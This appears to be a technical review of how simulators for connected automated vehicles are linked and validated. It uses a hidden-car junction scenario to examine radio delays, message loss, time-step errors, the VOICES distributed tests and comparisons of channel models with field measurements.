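The radio and signature figures are in line with *Deployment Feasibility Analysis of Post-Quantum Digital Signatures in Safety-Critical C-V2X Communication* (2026). Across its 24 scenarios, the mean delay was 50 to 53 ms, and 95% of delivered messages arrived within 96 to 98 ms. Nearly all of that delay is time spent waiting for the radio's reserved slot, which comes every 100 ms. A message that is ready at a random moment therefore waits 50 ms on average, and no more than 95 ms in 95% of cases. The decision stage assumes one or two cycles at 30 Hz. The US Federal Highway Administration's *Carma-platform v4.2.0* (2024) gives this as the target rate for commands from its driving software, CARMA Platform. The remaining times are illustrative assumptions.

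*VALISENS* (2025) measured much shorter radio delays on a test bed in Dresden, with a one-way average of 3 ms and a maximum of 5 ms. With delays this short, the approaching car would travel about 0.7 m less. During the total delay, it travels 5.3 m in the typical case and 9.2 m in the slow one, compared with the 6.9 m assumed earlier for a reaction time of 0.5 s. It can stop within the available 60 m in all of these cases.

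Lost messages matter more, because the receiving car has to wait for the next one. According to *A Zero-Knowledge Signature Framework for Efficient Post-Quantum Message Authentication* (2026), the European standard sets the interval between awareness messages at 100 to 1,000 ms, depending on the vehicle's movement and channel load. A car normally sends a new message before the 1,000 ms are up only if, since the last one, it has moved more than 4 m, changed speed by more than 0.5 m/s or turned by more than 4°. A crossing car at a steady 30 km/h covers 4 m in 0.48 s, so it sends about two messages a second. In the slow case, the approaching car has 2.5 s to spare, and five losses in a row would use all of it.

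This also changes the earlier estimate for random losses, which assumed ten messages a second. At two a second, the crossing car sends about five in the 2.7 s available, and with a 30% loss rate the chance of losing all five is 0.3⁵, or about one in 400. A testbed that sends ten messages a second regardless of movement would underestimate that chance.

A lockstep simulation leaves out the processing times in the table unless the tester adds them as delays. The simulated clock stops while the driving software computes, so fusion and decision otherwise take no simulated time. *CADET* (Sharma, Wang and Srivastava, 2026) keeps CARLA running while it waits for commands, and runs the driving software on real computers connected through an emulated network. This reduced repeatability only slightly, with safety measures varying by less than 5% across 20 repetitions.

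Sharma and colleagues used this set-up to study a pedestrian stepping out from behind a truck. In poor visibility, the car's own cameras typically detected the pedestrian too late, while a roadside camera preserved a safety margin. But the roadside computer needed more than 100 ms per detection once five to ten other vehicles were sending requests. The tests under load measured delays, not collisions, so they show a risk that lockstep testing would miss but not how many crashes it would cause.

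### OpenCAMS, CDASim and OpenCDA

All three testbeds combine SUMO with CARLA. *CDASim*, FHWA's fact sheet on its own testbed, lists MOSAIC as the manager and ns-3 as the radio simulator, along with virtual roadside equipment and a signal controller.

| | OpenCAMS | CDASim | OpenCDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Radio** | Cellular V2X in OMNeT++; buildings weaken the signal | Wi-Fi-based V2X in ns-3 in the 2023 release | No radio model in the 2021 version |
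| **Left ideal** | Certificate checks | Positions and detected objects in the 2022 version; the 2024 release added noisy lidar detections | Message delivery |
| **Driving software** | The user's own code; support for ROS 2 driving systems planned | CARMA Platform, which also drives real vehicles | Built-in Python prototype with replaceable modules |
| **Scaling** | CARLA can simulate a subset of vehicles, SUMO the rest | Several copies of each vehicle and roadside program, at about real-time speed | SUMO alone for large traffic studies, CARLA for individual cars |

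OpenCAMS has the most suitable radio model of these testbeds, but it still needs extra work to simulate the junction. Its utility for exporting obstacles from CARLA to the radio model exports only buildings, so the signal will pass through the parked truck unhindered unless the tester adds the truck separately. Certificate checks are listed as future work, so the simulation would also omit the wait for a full certificate. Ahmad and colleagues describe many possible uses of OpenCAMS but report no test results or running times for them.

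CDASim comes closest to running the same software in simulation and on the road. In the early version, according to FHWA's *Releases*, CARMA Platform received its own position and the list of nearby objects directly from CARLA, without error, which made its task much easier than on a road. The 2024 release could add noise to detections, but lidar was the only type of sensor it supported. The 2023 release simulated a type of radio that the United States is phasing out, so its pattern of message losses may not apply to cellular V2X.

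FHWA has used CDASim for a case similar to the hidden car. In *Perception Sharing for Cooperative Driving Automation (CDA) Using Sensor-Data-Sharing Messages*, delivery trucks hide a pedestrian from an automated car, and roadside equipment reports the pedestrian by radio. Collisions fell by up to 98% in the scenarios tested. A real vehicle running CARMA Platform later yielded to a hidden pedestrian in a demonstration in Atlanta. FHWA leaves varying delay, message loss and sensor error to future work. The 98% reduction therefore shows what shared perception can achieve when the message arrives, but it is little evidence of what would happen if a truck also blocked the radio signal.

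OpenCDA suits early work on algorithms because a researcher can replace a module with one line of code. A good result still has to be repeated with the software intended for the vehicle. Work on adding a radio simulator has been slow. Xu, Xiang and colleagues (2023) reported in *The OpenCDA Open-source Ecosystem for Cooperative Driving Automation Research* that a team in Munich was working on a link to ns-3. Two years later, Ahmad and colleagues still found no detailed method for connecting a radio simulator to OpenCDA.

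None of this shows how well the testbeds scale to a whole city. SUMO can simulate thousands of vehicles, but that does not help if each one also needs simulated sensors and its own driving software. *A Corridor-Scale CARLA-VISSIM Co-Simulation Framework for Multi-Intersection Urban Traffic* (2026) found that earlier work linking CARLA and SUMO had not covered corridors with many junctions, and paired CARLA with VISSIM, a commercial traffic simulator, to cover them.

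### How much detail a claim needs

Simplifying a simulated scene can remove the hazard being tested. Fizulin, Dolgov and Karpukhin (2026), in *Highly Detailed Simulation for Connected Automated Vehicle Cooperative Driving*, simulated the radio link between a car on a bridge and another passing underneath. In the full 3D scene, the link was down 42% of the time. When they flattened the scene and kept all other settings the same, it was never down, because the bridge deck no longer stood between the cars. Both figures come from a single simulated scene, so they show how much the geometry matters, not how often the link would fail under a real bridge. At the junction, a flat map would leave out the signal's path over the truck's roof, which might make reception look worse than it is.

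More detailed simulations take longer to run, however. FHWA slowed SUMO to about real time to keep the simulated roadside equipment synchronised. At that speed, 3,000 runs of 30 s each would take 25 hours on one machine. A larger testbed also has more ways to fail. CARMA Platform shut itself down almost half the time until the developers added a start-up delay. A detailed radio model also needs inputs such as the truck's height and the position of each antenna. If the tester has to guess them, the results will look more precise than they are.

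Simpler tools can simulate much of this. *V2X sensor* describes a CARLA extension that sends awareness messages and estimates signal loss with and without a clear line of sight. It doesn't need a separate network simulator. Eclipse MOSAIC (2022) added object detection with basic error models and a check for whether something blocks the view. Such a check may be enough for the hidden car. If the claim concerns the V2X warning, the simulation has to reproduce the sensors detecting the crossing car only at 15 m, but it doesn't need a realistic camera image.

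To find a fault in the braking software, a tester can feed it messages directly and use the computing time saved to run more scenarios. To compare the design that brakes on the first message with the one that waits for three, the tester needs a simulation with realistic runs of consecutive lost messages. To claim that the function fails in fewer than 0.1% of approaches, the tester needs to simulate the rules for sending messages, the truck's effect on the signal, the certificate checks and the processing delays.

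A tester can get much of that detail without recalculating it in every run. Fizulin and colleagues calculate the radio link once along the vehicles' paths and save the result as a trace for later simulations. At the junction, a tester could do this for several hundred combinations of speed and truck position, then replay the traces in thousands of fast runs. This works because the approaching car's path does not depend on the messages until it accepts the first one and brakes. In a platoon, each message changes the gaps between the trucks, which changes the radio conditions for the next message, so the radio and vehicle simulators have to run together throughout.

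## Errors created by connecting simulators

A traffic model and a vehicle model can produce wrong results when they run together, even if the traffic model reproduces measured traffic and the vehicle model matches measured braking distances. Developers usually validate each model with inputs they trust, such as recorded speeds. In a linked testbed, the inputs come from another simulator and may arrive late, rounded or converted into another format.

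Wagner, Groh and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Cross-Verification and Use of Simulation in the Assessment of Automated Driving*, traced such errors through a chain of programs. They recorded a real drive in which a car cut in ahead of an automated car travelling at 100 km/h and then braked. They converted the recording into a scenario file and replayed it with the same driving software. They identified which stage had added which error by comparing the vehicles' paths before and after each stage.

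The automated car's sensors had placed the other car about 1.4 m farther away than it was. A replay built from more accurate reference positions removed this error, so the software received different data than it had on the road and could behave differently. Converting the sensor data to the scenario format also made the replay less faithful, because the format required speeds and positions to agree. The sensed values did not agree, and the conversion moved the speeds closer to their true values.

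### The time step at the junction

Between two exchanges, each simulator treats the last state it received from the other as still true. With a time step of 0.1 s, the approaching car's position in the radio simulator can therefore be out of date by as much as

13.9 m/s × 0.1 s ≈ 1.4 m,

and by half that on average. If the data pass through two such exchanges in turn, the error can reach 2.8 m.

Whether 1.4 m matters depends on the margin. If the message arrives at 60 m, the car has 37 m to spare, so reacting one step late cannot change the verdict. If no message arrives, reacting one step late raises the speed at the crossing point from about 35 to 38 km/h, making the crash more severe without changing the verdict.

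Between these cases, a delay of one time step can reverse the verdict. The car needs 23 m to stop. Suppose the truck blocks the early messages and the first one gets through when the car is 24 m from the crossing point. The car stops 1 m short if the software receives the message at once, but reaches the crossing point at about 8 km/h if the software receives it a full step late. The verdict can change in this way whenever the first message arrives between 23 m and 24.4 m. If it were equally likely to arrive anywhere between 60 m and 15 m, about 3% of runs would fall within that range. That hardly matters to a tester looking for faults, but it is 30 times the 0.1% failure rate that the tester may want to demonstrate.

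The time step also affects surrogate safety measures. If the log records positions every 0.1 s, the post-encroachment time (PET) can be wrong by up to 0.1 s, so a run with a measured PET of 0.95 s could have a true PET above or below a 1.0 s limit.

Some old data are realistic. On a real road, a car crossing at 30 km/h that sends two messages a second leaves its receivers with positions up to 4 m out of date. The tester should keep that delay and remove only the part that the time step adds. A time-step error makes the two simulators' positions for the same car differ by an amount that grows with the car's speed and falls to zero when it stops.

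### Wrong order and wrong delays

A testbed that exchanges data every 0.1 s passes messages on only at the end of each step, no matter how precisely the network simulator times them. For example, messages decoded at 12.03 s and 12.08 s both reach the driving software at 12.1 s. If the software reads the older message last, the crossing car appears to jump backwards.

The order of operations within a step also affects when a warning can take effect. In the synchronisation loop described earlier, the cars move before the radios transmit, so a warning cannot affect braking until the next pass. If the radios transmitted first, it could do so one step sooner, when the car was 1.4 m farther from the crossing point. Ordering errors appear in the logs as effects that precede their causes, such as a car braking before its warning arrives.

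Testers can also count a delay twice. A radio simulator may already include the 50 ms that a message typically waits for its slot. If the tester adds another 50 ms to the driving software as "V2X latency", the simulated car brakes 0.7 m too late. Testers can also leave a delay out, which makes the system look better than it is. For example, the driving software team may assume that the vehicle model includes the 200 ms in which braking force builds up, while the vehicle team assumes that the driving software includes it. The simulated car then starts braking 2.8 m too early. To find either mistake, the tester can follow one message through the logs and compare the sum of the individual delays with the total time from the sender's position estimate to the receiver's braking.

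### The VOICES tests

A series of US government tests using VOICES (Virtual Open Innovation Collaborative Environment for Safety) recorded many of these errors. VOICES connects simulators and real vehicles at distant sites over a secure network, so organisations can test their systems together without handing over their software. According to USDOT, such a test also needs a common data language, a shared scenario, and the vehicles and equipment to be tested. The research organisation MITRE now runs the platform.

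The VOICES tests ran in real time, without a simulated clock that waited for the slowest program. A simulator that fell behind therefore delivered its data late, and internet delays affected the results.

| | Integration test, 2022 | Pilot 1, 2023 | Pilot 2, 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sites** | 3 | 4 | 8 |
| **Vehicles** | One real car leading two simulated ones | Up to two simulated cars with different driving software | Up to five driving systems, two of them controlling real cars |
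| **Mean one-way delay** | 16–55 ms in sample results | 47–66 ms in sample results | Typically 30–60 ms |
| **Main problems** | A frozen computer, missing messages, unsynchronised clocks | Unsynchronised clocks, sensitivity to starting order | Queues of old updates, cars that froze and jumped |
| **Main change** | Showed that the sites could be linked | Passed V2X messages on without decoding them | Discarded outdated vehicle positions |

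The Federal Highway Administration's *VOICES Cooperative Driving Automation Proof-of-Concept Systems Integration Test 1* (2024) describes a platoon of simulated cars that formed behind a real car in Virginia and slowed for a work zone. The simulated cars ran on computers in Virginia and Georgia. The exchange of messages that admits a car to the platoon took 129 ms on average, compared with 21.7 ms between real cars in field tests. A car at the junction would travel 1.5 m in the extra time. For two of the runs, the separately logged stages added up to only 82 ms, partly because nobody logged how long the real car took to process a request.

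The work-zone messages never reached the simulated cars' driving software because the last program in the chain did not convert them. The cars still slowed because they were following a car that had slowed, and the run counted as a success. Someone who checked only the speeds could have concluded that every connection between the programs was working.

For Pilot 1, engineers stopped unpacking and repacking each V2X message on its way between sites. According to the Federal Highway Administration's *Virtual Open Innovation Collaborative Environment for Safety (VOICES) Distributed Testing Pilot Test* (2024), this cut the time to prepare an awareness message from 0.75 ms to between 0.1 and 0.2 ms. That reduction is tiny compared with the network delay, but the change also removed a step that could corrupt the data.

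Clocks remained a problem. In one test, messages from Ohio to Los Angeles appeared to take 4.6 ms and those in the other direction 139 ms. If the true delay was the same both ways, the two errors cancel in the average:

true delay = (4.6 + 139) / 2 ≈ 72 ms

clock difference = (139 − 4.6) / 2 ≈ 67 ms

Another computer's clock was wrong by 4 to 5 s. A car at 50 km/h travels 56 to 69 m in that time, about the full length of the approach to the junction.

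The Federal Highway Administration's *Virtual Open Innovation Collaborative Environment for Safety (VOICES™) Distributed Testing Pilot Test* (2026) reports that in Pilot 2, the program that passed position updates to CARLA could not keep up with eight vehicles each sending ten updates a second. Cars at other sites appeared about a second late at first and more than a minute late as the test went on, although the test system itself added only about 5 to 10 ms to the network delay. The engineers changed the program to apply several updates at once and keep only the newest for each vehicle, accepting the loss of the positions in between. Losing those positions is acceptable in a test of whether the sites can work together, but it could hide a brief hesitation by the crossing car.

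Some delays were much longer than the typical ones. The agency's laboratory used a mobile-phone connection, and in one run messages to it took about 180 to 235 ms on average and up to 3.5 s. A car at 50 km/h covers almost 49 m in 3.5 s. During such spikes, cars froze on the screen and then jumped to their current positions. In an earlier connectivity test, awareness messages from the site in Ohio took 7 to 19 s on average, depending on the destination, while messages to that site took only 38 to 73 ms. A wrong clock that made messages from the site look too slow would also have made messages to it look too fast, so a queue of unsent messages is a more likely cause.

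These tests were better at exposing incompatible systems than at measuring safety. In Pilot 2, almost every organisation had to adjust its vehicles to keep them from crashing in the shared simulation. A crash rate from the same runs would reflect the internet connections as well as the driving software. *A Parallel Development and Testing Framework for Cooperative Driving Automation* (Han, 2024) uses distributed testing to expose incompatible systems, as one step between a prototype and deployment. It is a dissertation from the University of California, Los Angeles, which took part in both pilots.

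### Lanes, tyres and maps

When CARLA copies a car that SUMO is moving along a lane, CARLA receives the car's position but not the tyre forces that would have moved it there. The copy can stop more abruptly than its tyres would allow, or slide sideways when it changes lane.

Pilot 2 produced several such mismatches. Two of the cars got their positions from outside CARLA and stayed level on slopes, so the engineers had to calculate the gradient from the map. The simulators for two other cars ran slightly faster than real time, and those cars reported speeds higher than the 16 km/h at which they appeared to move. The engineers therefore recalculated the speed of every simulated car from its successive positions, then had to smooth the results because they were so noisy.

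At the junction, that noise could change the number of warnings. If one copied position is wrong by 10 cm and the next, 0.1 s later, is correct, the speed calculated from them is wrong by 1 m/s. In Europe, a speed change of 0.5 m/s triggers a new awareness message. A crossing car that should send two messages a second could therefore send as many as ten, giving the approaching car more chances of a warning than on a real road.

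Mixing real and simulated cars adds another mismatch. In the 2022 test, the real car in one set of runs braked harder than the simulated car behind it, and the gap between them shrank below the intended distance. The simulated cars also sped up and slowed down when they should have held a constant speed. The Federal Highway Administration suggests that CARLA's simplified physics may be a cause, and that network delay may also have made the cars slow to accelerate and brake. The test could not distinguish between these two possible causes.

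The simulators' maps can also disagree. Pilot 1 used a fictional town that CARLA places at zero latitude and zero longitude, in the Atlantic Ocean. The usual tool for creating the V2X message that describes a junction's lanes requires the user to trace them on a satellite image, so the engineers had to convert the town's road file into another format and trace that instead. If such a conversion shifts the lanes by 2 m, a car waiting at the stop line in one simulator may be inside the junction in another. If the radio simulator places the truck a metre farther from the corner than CARLA does, the signal may get past it too early. A misplaced map usually shifts a car by the same distance whether it is moving or parked, which distinguishes a map error from a time-step error.

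### Different results from the same inputs

Runs with identical inputs can end differently if the outcome depends on how busy a computer is, which program finishes first or random seeds that nobody fixed. In the 2022 VOICES test, one of the eight runs failed when the last car in the platoon left the road. The six-year-old laptop that simulated the car had apparently frozen for a moment. In another run, that laptop took 250 ms on average, and up to 6.7 s, to convert an awareness message, compared with 0.75 ms on a newer computer. The laptop also stalled in runs that succeeded, so whether a run failed depended on when the laptop stalled. With only eight runs, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate is 0.3% to 53%.

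Starting conditions had a similar effect. In Pilot 1, the cars interacted more reliably when the engineers started one of them before the other. In Pilot 2, one car drove the same route alone three times and came to a full stop at the traffic light only once, because it reached the light at different points in the signal's cycle.

Pilot 2 also suggests that results vary more between runs when more systems interact. The standard deviation of each car's estimated energy use was between 0.7% and 2.5% of the mean when the cars drove alone, and between 2.0% and 4.2% when all five drove together. It rose for every car. There were only three runs alone and five together, but the pattern is plausible because each car reacts to variations in the movement of the car ahead. Sharma and colleagues found similar variation, less than 5% over 20 repetitions. A difference of a few per cent doesn't matter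 when a car stops with 37 m to spare, but it can determine whether the car stops in time when the margin is half a metre.

Repeating a run two or three times can easily miss the problem. If a testbed gives the wrong verdict in one run out of eight, three repetitions will all be correct 67% of the time, since (7/8)³ = 0.67. The tester needs 23 repetitions to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one wrong verdict. If the testbed is wrong in 1% of runs, about 300 repetitions are needed for the same chance.

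### Checking the linked simulators

The following checks are most useful on scenarios close to the limit, such as one where the first message arrives 24 m before the crossing point. Before starting, the tester synchronises the clocks, fixes the random numbers and records the software versions. For every run, the tester logs the verdict, the closest distance between the cars and when braking begins.

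1. **Repeat the identical run.** The spread of the results shows how large a change has to be before the tester can attribute it to anything else. If the verdict varies, the cause has to be found before the other checks can mean much.
2. **Halve the time step.** The tester keeps the message rate and the sensor rate unchanged, because a testbed that sends one message per step would otherwise send twice as many. Suppose that the car stops 0.6 m short of the crossing point with a step of 100 ms and 1.3 m short with 50 ms. If the error is proportional to the step, the distance without it would be 1.3 + (1.3 − 0.6) = 2.0 m. A third run at 25 ms should then give about 1.65 m. If it doesn't, the error is not simply proportional and the tester should not rely on the extrapolation.
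3. **Switch off one link at a time.** Without V2X messages, the approaching car should hit the crossing car at about 35 km/h. If it still stops in time, it is getting the information some other way. This is a realistic concern, because one car in Pilot 2 read the positions of other vehicles directly from CARLA and did not need their awareness messages. The same check would have shown that the work-zone messages made no difference to the simulated cars in 2022.
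4. **Replace one simulator.** The tester can swap one network simulator for another, or replace CARLA's vehicle physics with the simple stopping-distance formula. If the verdict changes, the tester compares the logs to find the first moment at which the two versions differ.

If a scenario's verdict changes in any of these checks by more than the variation between repeated runs can explain, the tester should treat that scenario as unresolved until the cause is known. Shortening the time step or correcting a map may be enough to resolve it. To support a claim about a failure rate, the tester must also run the checks on a sample of ordinary scenarios to estimate what share of all verdicts is unstable.

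Passing the checks shows that the verdict holds across the time steps, computers and replacement simulators that the tester tried, but the models can still be wrong. Halving the time step brings the result closer to the model's exact answer, even if the model lets the signal pass straight through the truck. Two network simulators may use the same formula for signal loss, and both may read the truck's position from the same faulty map. Repeated runs can also reproduce the same error each time. Wagner and colleagues maintain that a simulation can never be validated as a whole and propose checking it locally, against individual real drives. For the hidden car, that means measuring how many messages get past a real parked truck.

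## Modelling the radio link and checking it against measurements

A receiver can decode a V2X message only if the signal is strong enough compared with the noise and any other transmissions arriving at the same time. Engineers express this ratio in decibels (dB), where every 10 dB is a factor of ten. The minimum ratio depends on how densely the sender packs the data, and *VaN3Twin* uses 10 dB.

### What decides whether a message arrives

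Suppose that the crossing car is travelling at 30 km/h on a collision course. When the approaching car is 60 m from the crossing point, the crossing car is 36 m from it, and the two cars are 70 m apart. *Deployment Feasibility Analysis of Post-Quantum Digital Signatures in Safety-Critical C-V2X Communication* gives formulas for how much a signal weakens on the way:

clear path: L = 22 log₁₀ d + 28 + 20 log₁₀ f

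blocked path: L = 36.7 log₁₀ d + 22.7 + 26 log₁₀ f

L is the loss in dB, d the distance in metres and f the frequency in GHz. The first formula holds up to a distance that depends on antenna height, about 177 m for effective heights of 1.5 m. At 70 m and 5.9 GHz, the signal loses 84 dB on a clear path and 110 dB on a blocked one. With the transmit power and noise level in *NS3Learn*, the signal can lose 117 dB before it is as weak as the noise. It therefore arrives 33 dB above the noise level on the clear path but only 7 dB above it on the blocked one, which is 3 dB too little.

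The signal strengthens as the cars approach each other. According to the blocked-path formula, messages start to get through when the approaching car is 49 m from the crossing point, which is enough because the car needs 23 m to stop. If other transmissions raise the background level by 10 dB, messages start to get through at 26 m. At two messages a second, the next one may not come until the car has travelled another 7 m, leaving 19 m, which is too short to stop.

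These formulas come from guidelines for small urban phone cells, where buildings block the path. A truck is smaller, and some of the signal can bend over its roof or reflect off a wall across the street. The signal loss behind a truck is probably less than the formulas give, but the tester has to measure it to know.

Reflections can also weaken a signal, because copies that travel by different routes reinforce or cancel each other. At 5.9 GHz, a change of 2.5 cm in the difference between two route lengths can turn reinforcement into cancellation, or the reverse. A car at 50 km/h covers that distance in 2 ms, so such a dip usually causes the loss of a single message, whereas a parked truck can block many in a row.

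Other cars' messages can interfere with a signal that would otherwise be strong enough to receive. Two cellular radios in direct mode may pick the same slot, and a radio cannot receive while it is transmitting. When two messages overlap, the receiver sometimes still decodes the stronger one, which favours nearby senders. In the ns-3 simulations behind *NS3Learn*, 95% of messages arrived when two or three transmitting cars were in range, but only 19% arrived when there were about 60. The type of surroundings was the same throughout, so the larger number of transmitting cars caused the drop.

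Cars send European awareness messages at irregular intervals, but cellular radios reserve regular slots. *OpenCV2X* (McCarthy, Burbano-Abril and colleagues, 2021) reports that radios then often abandon their reservations, which wastes slots and causes more message collisions. A simulation with ten evenly spaced messages a second leaves out this effect. Deliberate jamming would add more interference.

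A tester can log the channel busy ratio to report how crowded the radio channel was during a test. *Exploiting Repetitions and Interference Cancellation for the 6G-V2X Sidelink Autonomous Mode* (2026) defines this ratio as the share of the channel's subdivisions, over 100 ms, in which a radio senses power above a set threshold.

### A fixed range, a statistical model and ray tracing

| | Fixed range | Statistical channel model | Ray tracing |
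|---|---|---|---|
| **Method** | Every message within a set distance arrives | Formulas and random numbers give the signal strength for a type of place | Software follows the signal's paths through a 3D scene |
| **Inputs** | One distance | Type of surroundings, power, antenna heights | Shapes, materials and positions of all relevant objects |
| **Computing cost** | Negligible | Low | 0.17 s per update for 5 vehicles, 0.45 s for 60 |
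| **Likely error at the junction** | The truck has no effect | The blockage comes and goes at random | The scene lacks an object or gives it the wrong material |

A fixed range leaves out the effect of crowding as well as the truck. The unmodified radio model that *NS3Learn* used for comparison behaved much like a fixed range and delivered every message at every traffic density.

A statistical model can reproduce the average for a type of street without representing any particular street. The simulator that *VaN3Twin* extends, ms-van3t, uses a standard formula for the probability of a clear path:

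P = min(18/d, 1) · (1 − e^(−d/36)) + e^(−d/36)

At 70 m, the modelled probability of a clear path is 36%, whether or not a truck is parked at the corner. If the simulator makes a new random draw for each message, about one message in three will have a clear path even though the truck never moves. The simulation then shows scattered losses instead of a long run of lost messages, which makes the warning look more reliable than it is. The models in ms-van3t also treat a vehicle blocking the path as a building.

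The choice of statistical channel model can largely determine a test's result. *RVE-CV2X* (Shah, Saifuddin and colleagues, 2021) simulated 100 and 200 cars on a straight road with two channel models. At 600 m, almost no messages were lost with the freeway model, but about 90% were lost with the urban one.

*VaN3Twin* sends the vehicles' positions to a ray tracer instead of using random draws. The ray tracer adds up the signal paths that reach the receiver directly, by reflection or through objects, and *VaN3Twin* stores the result until a vehicle has moved a set distance. The times in the table are for a workstation with a graphics card and at most three interactions with objects per path. At one update every 0.1 s, the 4.3 s approach to the junction needs 43 updates, or about 7 s of computing, so 3,000 runs would take only about six hours.

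Ray tracing does not model which cars transmit at the same time, so the tester still needs a network simulator, which can take much longer to run. Simulating 40 s of traffic in ns-3 took Shah and colleagues 24 minutes with 100 cars and more than 14 hours with 1,000 cars.

### Reception ratio, age of information and long silences

Some researchers calculate the packet reception ratio, the share of messages decoded, separately for each distance instead of for all receivers up to that distance. This is more informative because the ratio for all receivers within 300 m can be high when most cars on the same street have a clear path, even if one car behind a truck receives nothing.

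Age of information measures how old the receiver's latest knowledge is. At time t it is

A(t) = t − u(t),

where u(t) is the time at which the sender generated the newest message received so far. If messages take 50 ms to arrive and the sender generates one every 100 ms, the age varies between 50 and 150 ms. After k losses in a row it peaks at

50 ms + (k + 1) × 100 ms,

so five losses raise it to 650 ms.

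The average loss rate does not show how often five messages in a row are lost. If a link loses 20% of its messages independently, the chance that a given run of five is lost is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. Now suppose that a link works perfectly for 8 s, loses everything for 2 s because something blocks the path, and then repeats the pattern. Its average loss is also 20%, but of every 100 positions at which a run of five messages can start, 16 fall early enough in the blockage for all five to be lost. The chance is therefore 16%, or 500 times as high. The age of information peaks at 2.15 s, during which a crossing car at 30 km/h travels 18 m.

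Testers can simulate such silences without ray tracing by using a two-state model, often called the Gilbert–Elliott model. In its simplest form, the link is either open or blocked and may switch state before each message. For an average loss of 20% and an average silence of 20 messages, the probability of switching is 1.25% from open to blocked and 5% from blocked to open. The probability of five losses in a row is 0.2 × 0.95⁴, again about 16%. Testers need measurements to set both switching probabilities, because links with the same average loss can have silences of very different lengths.

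Until the first message arrives, the approaching car has no information about the hidden car, so the age of that information cannot be measured. The most useful figure at the junction is therefore the distance remaining when the approaching car decodes that message.

In the traffic simulations with *NS3Learn*, after half a second of silence a following car widened its gap, and a car near a junction stopped at the line if it had lost contact with the traffic signal. With a formula-based radio model that delivered most messages, average speed rose from 3.79 to 4.11 m/s as more cars had radios. With *NS3Learn* it fell to 3.36 m/s, and moving cars braked hard 2.2 times as often. With the function switched off, the average was 3.77 m/s. Changing only the radio model changed whether the function appeared to help or harm, although a less cautious response to silence might have done better on the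 same channel.

### Comparisons with field measurements

Only a comparison with real measurements counts as validation. *Agile Calibration Process of Full-Stack Simulation Frameworks for V2X Communications* (Mavromatis, Tassi and colleagues, 2017) reports an early comparison, made in Bristol. The team adjusted the Veins simulator to match two Wi-Fi-based radios, first in a chamber that absorbs reflections and then beside urban, suburban and rural roads. The radios were on stationary tripods, and the team measured how much data a saturated link could carry, but not what share of awareness messages arrived.

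In the chamber, the simulated and measured data rates differed by no more than about 1 Mbit/s. The team had to multiply the simulated variation in arrival times by 56,000 to reach the right order of magnitude. They attributed the difference to the real devices' single-core processors, which Veins does not simulate. On the suburban road at 200 m, the weaker radio delivered nothing at two of the fastest settings, while Veins predicted 3 and 1.2 Mbit/s. Awareness messages normally use slower, more robust settings, but overestimating the data rate makes a safety function look better than it is.

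Mavromatis and colleagues recommend comparing trends instead of absolute values, which may be enough to rank two designs. At the junction, however, the tester needs to know whether the first message arrives before or after the 23 m mark, and a correct trend is not enough to determine that.

*VaN3Twin* (2025) offers a more relevant comparison. On an open road near Vercelli in Italy and in central Turin, a parked car sent awareness messages at fixed intervals over Wi-Fi-based radio while another car drove past and recorded every message it received. The team then recreated both drives with ray tracing and with the statistical model in ms-van3t, and calculated how often the simulated outcome for a message, received or lost, differed from the measured one.

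| Site | Statistical model | Ray tracing |
|---|---|---|
| Open road | 12.8% | 6.5% |
| Central Turin | 27.9% | 8.2% |

The Turin drive resembles the junction. The two cars were on perpendicular streets and had a clear path between them only briefly, near the middle of the drive. Ray tracing did much better there because it accounted for the positions of the buildings. The team expects that adding more parked cars, trees and street furniture to the scene would reduce the remaining error.

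The effect of an 8.2% disagreement at the junction depends on where the errors fall. At ten messages a second, it would affect three or four of the 43 messages sent during the approach. Scattered errors would hardly change when the warning arrives, but if they all fell where the signal first gets past the corner, the simulated warning would come about 5 m too early or too late. The same calculation for the statistical model gives about 17 m. The published ratio does not show where the errors fall, and it does not distinguish messages that wrongly arrive in the simulation from those that are wrongly lost.

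Each site had only one transmitting test car, so the comparison provides little evidence about crowded channels. *NS3Learn* also cites a 2025 study by Gammaa and colleagues that calibrated a channel model in Veins against message delivery measured in a city.

### Agreement with a formula or another simulator

Many papers use "validated" for something weaker than a comparison with measurements. McCarthy and colleagues checked OpenCV2X, an open-source simulator of cellular V2X, against an analytical model, a set of formulas for the same radio system. Such a check is good at finding programming errors, but it cannot show that real radios or streets behave as the formulas assume.

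Shah and colleagues compared their faster simulator with ns-3 in 16 combinations of traffic density, bandwidth and channel model, and found similar loss rates in all of them. However, the time between received messages differed at distances beyond 400 m in the combination of 500 cars, the urban channel model and the narrower bandwidth. They left this difference uncorrected because distant cars matter less for safety, which is reasonable for two cars 70 m apart. It still confirms that two simulators can produce similar average loss rates but different gaps between received messages. Both simulators also used the same channel models and the same rule for decoding errors, so the comparison would not have revealed an error in either.

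*NS3Learn* is a set of formulas fitted to ns-3 results. The formulas imitate ns-3 well, with delivery rates that differ from the simulator's by 6 percentage points on average. In ns-3, radios missed 9% to 10.5% of messages because they were transmitting at the time, although their transmissions should have occupied only 1% to 2.5% of the time. *NS3Learn* acknowledges that this may be a quirk of the simulator, in which case the formulas reproduce it.

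Disagreement between simulators is easier to interpret than agreement, because it shows that something needs explaining. In *Comparative Study of Simulators for Vehicular Networks*, Saghir, Karunathilake and Förster (2024) ran nominally the same Bremen traffic in ns-3 and OMNeT++. In the 50 s simulations, 76% of messages arrived in ns-3 and 87% in OMNeT++; in the 100 s simulations, 4.2% and 41% did. One likely reason is that ns-3 created all the cars' radios at the start, while OMNeT++ added them as the cars entered. The two simulators may therefore have had very different numbers of active radios, in which case the gap is weak evidence of which one models the channel better.

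### Delays measured on 5G networks

Some cooperative functions depend on the mobile network because a cloud computer controls the car. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Communication-Latency-Aware Co-Simulation Platform...*, simulated such a car based on delays measured on 5G networks in China and Hungary. The Chinese measurements were taken at 0, 20 and 40 km/h at a test site in Shanghai, and the Hungarian ones in five trials of about two minutes each on a proving ground. The team fitted the measurements with a gamma distribution, a skewed curve that allows for occasional long delays, and drew a new delay from it in every control cycle. The simulated car started at 90 to 130 km/h on a motorway. In some runs, other cars deliberately braked hard or cut in.

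In the first version of the paper, the team concluded that delay "does not significantly affect the safety performance" and mainly reduces comfort. In the second version, they concluded that ordinary delays cause no additional collisions but make already extreme situations more critical. They also added a case using only the slowest 1% of measured delays, in which collisions rose markedly when other cars provoked conflicts.

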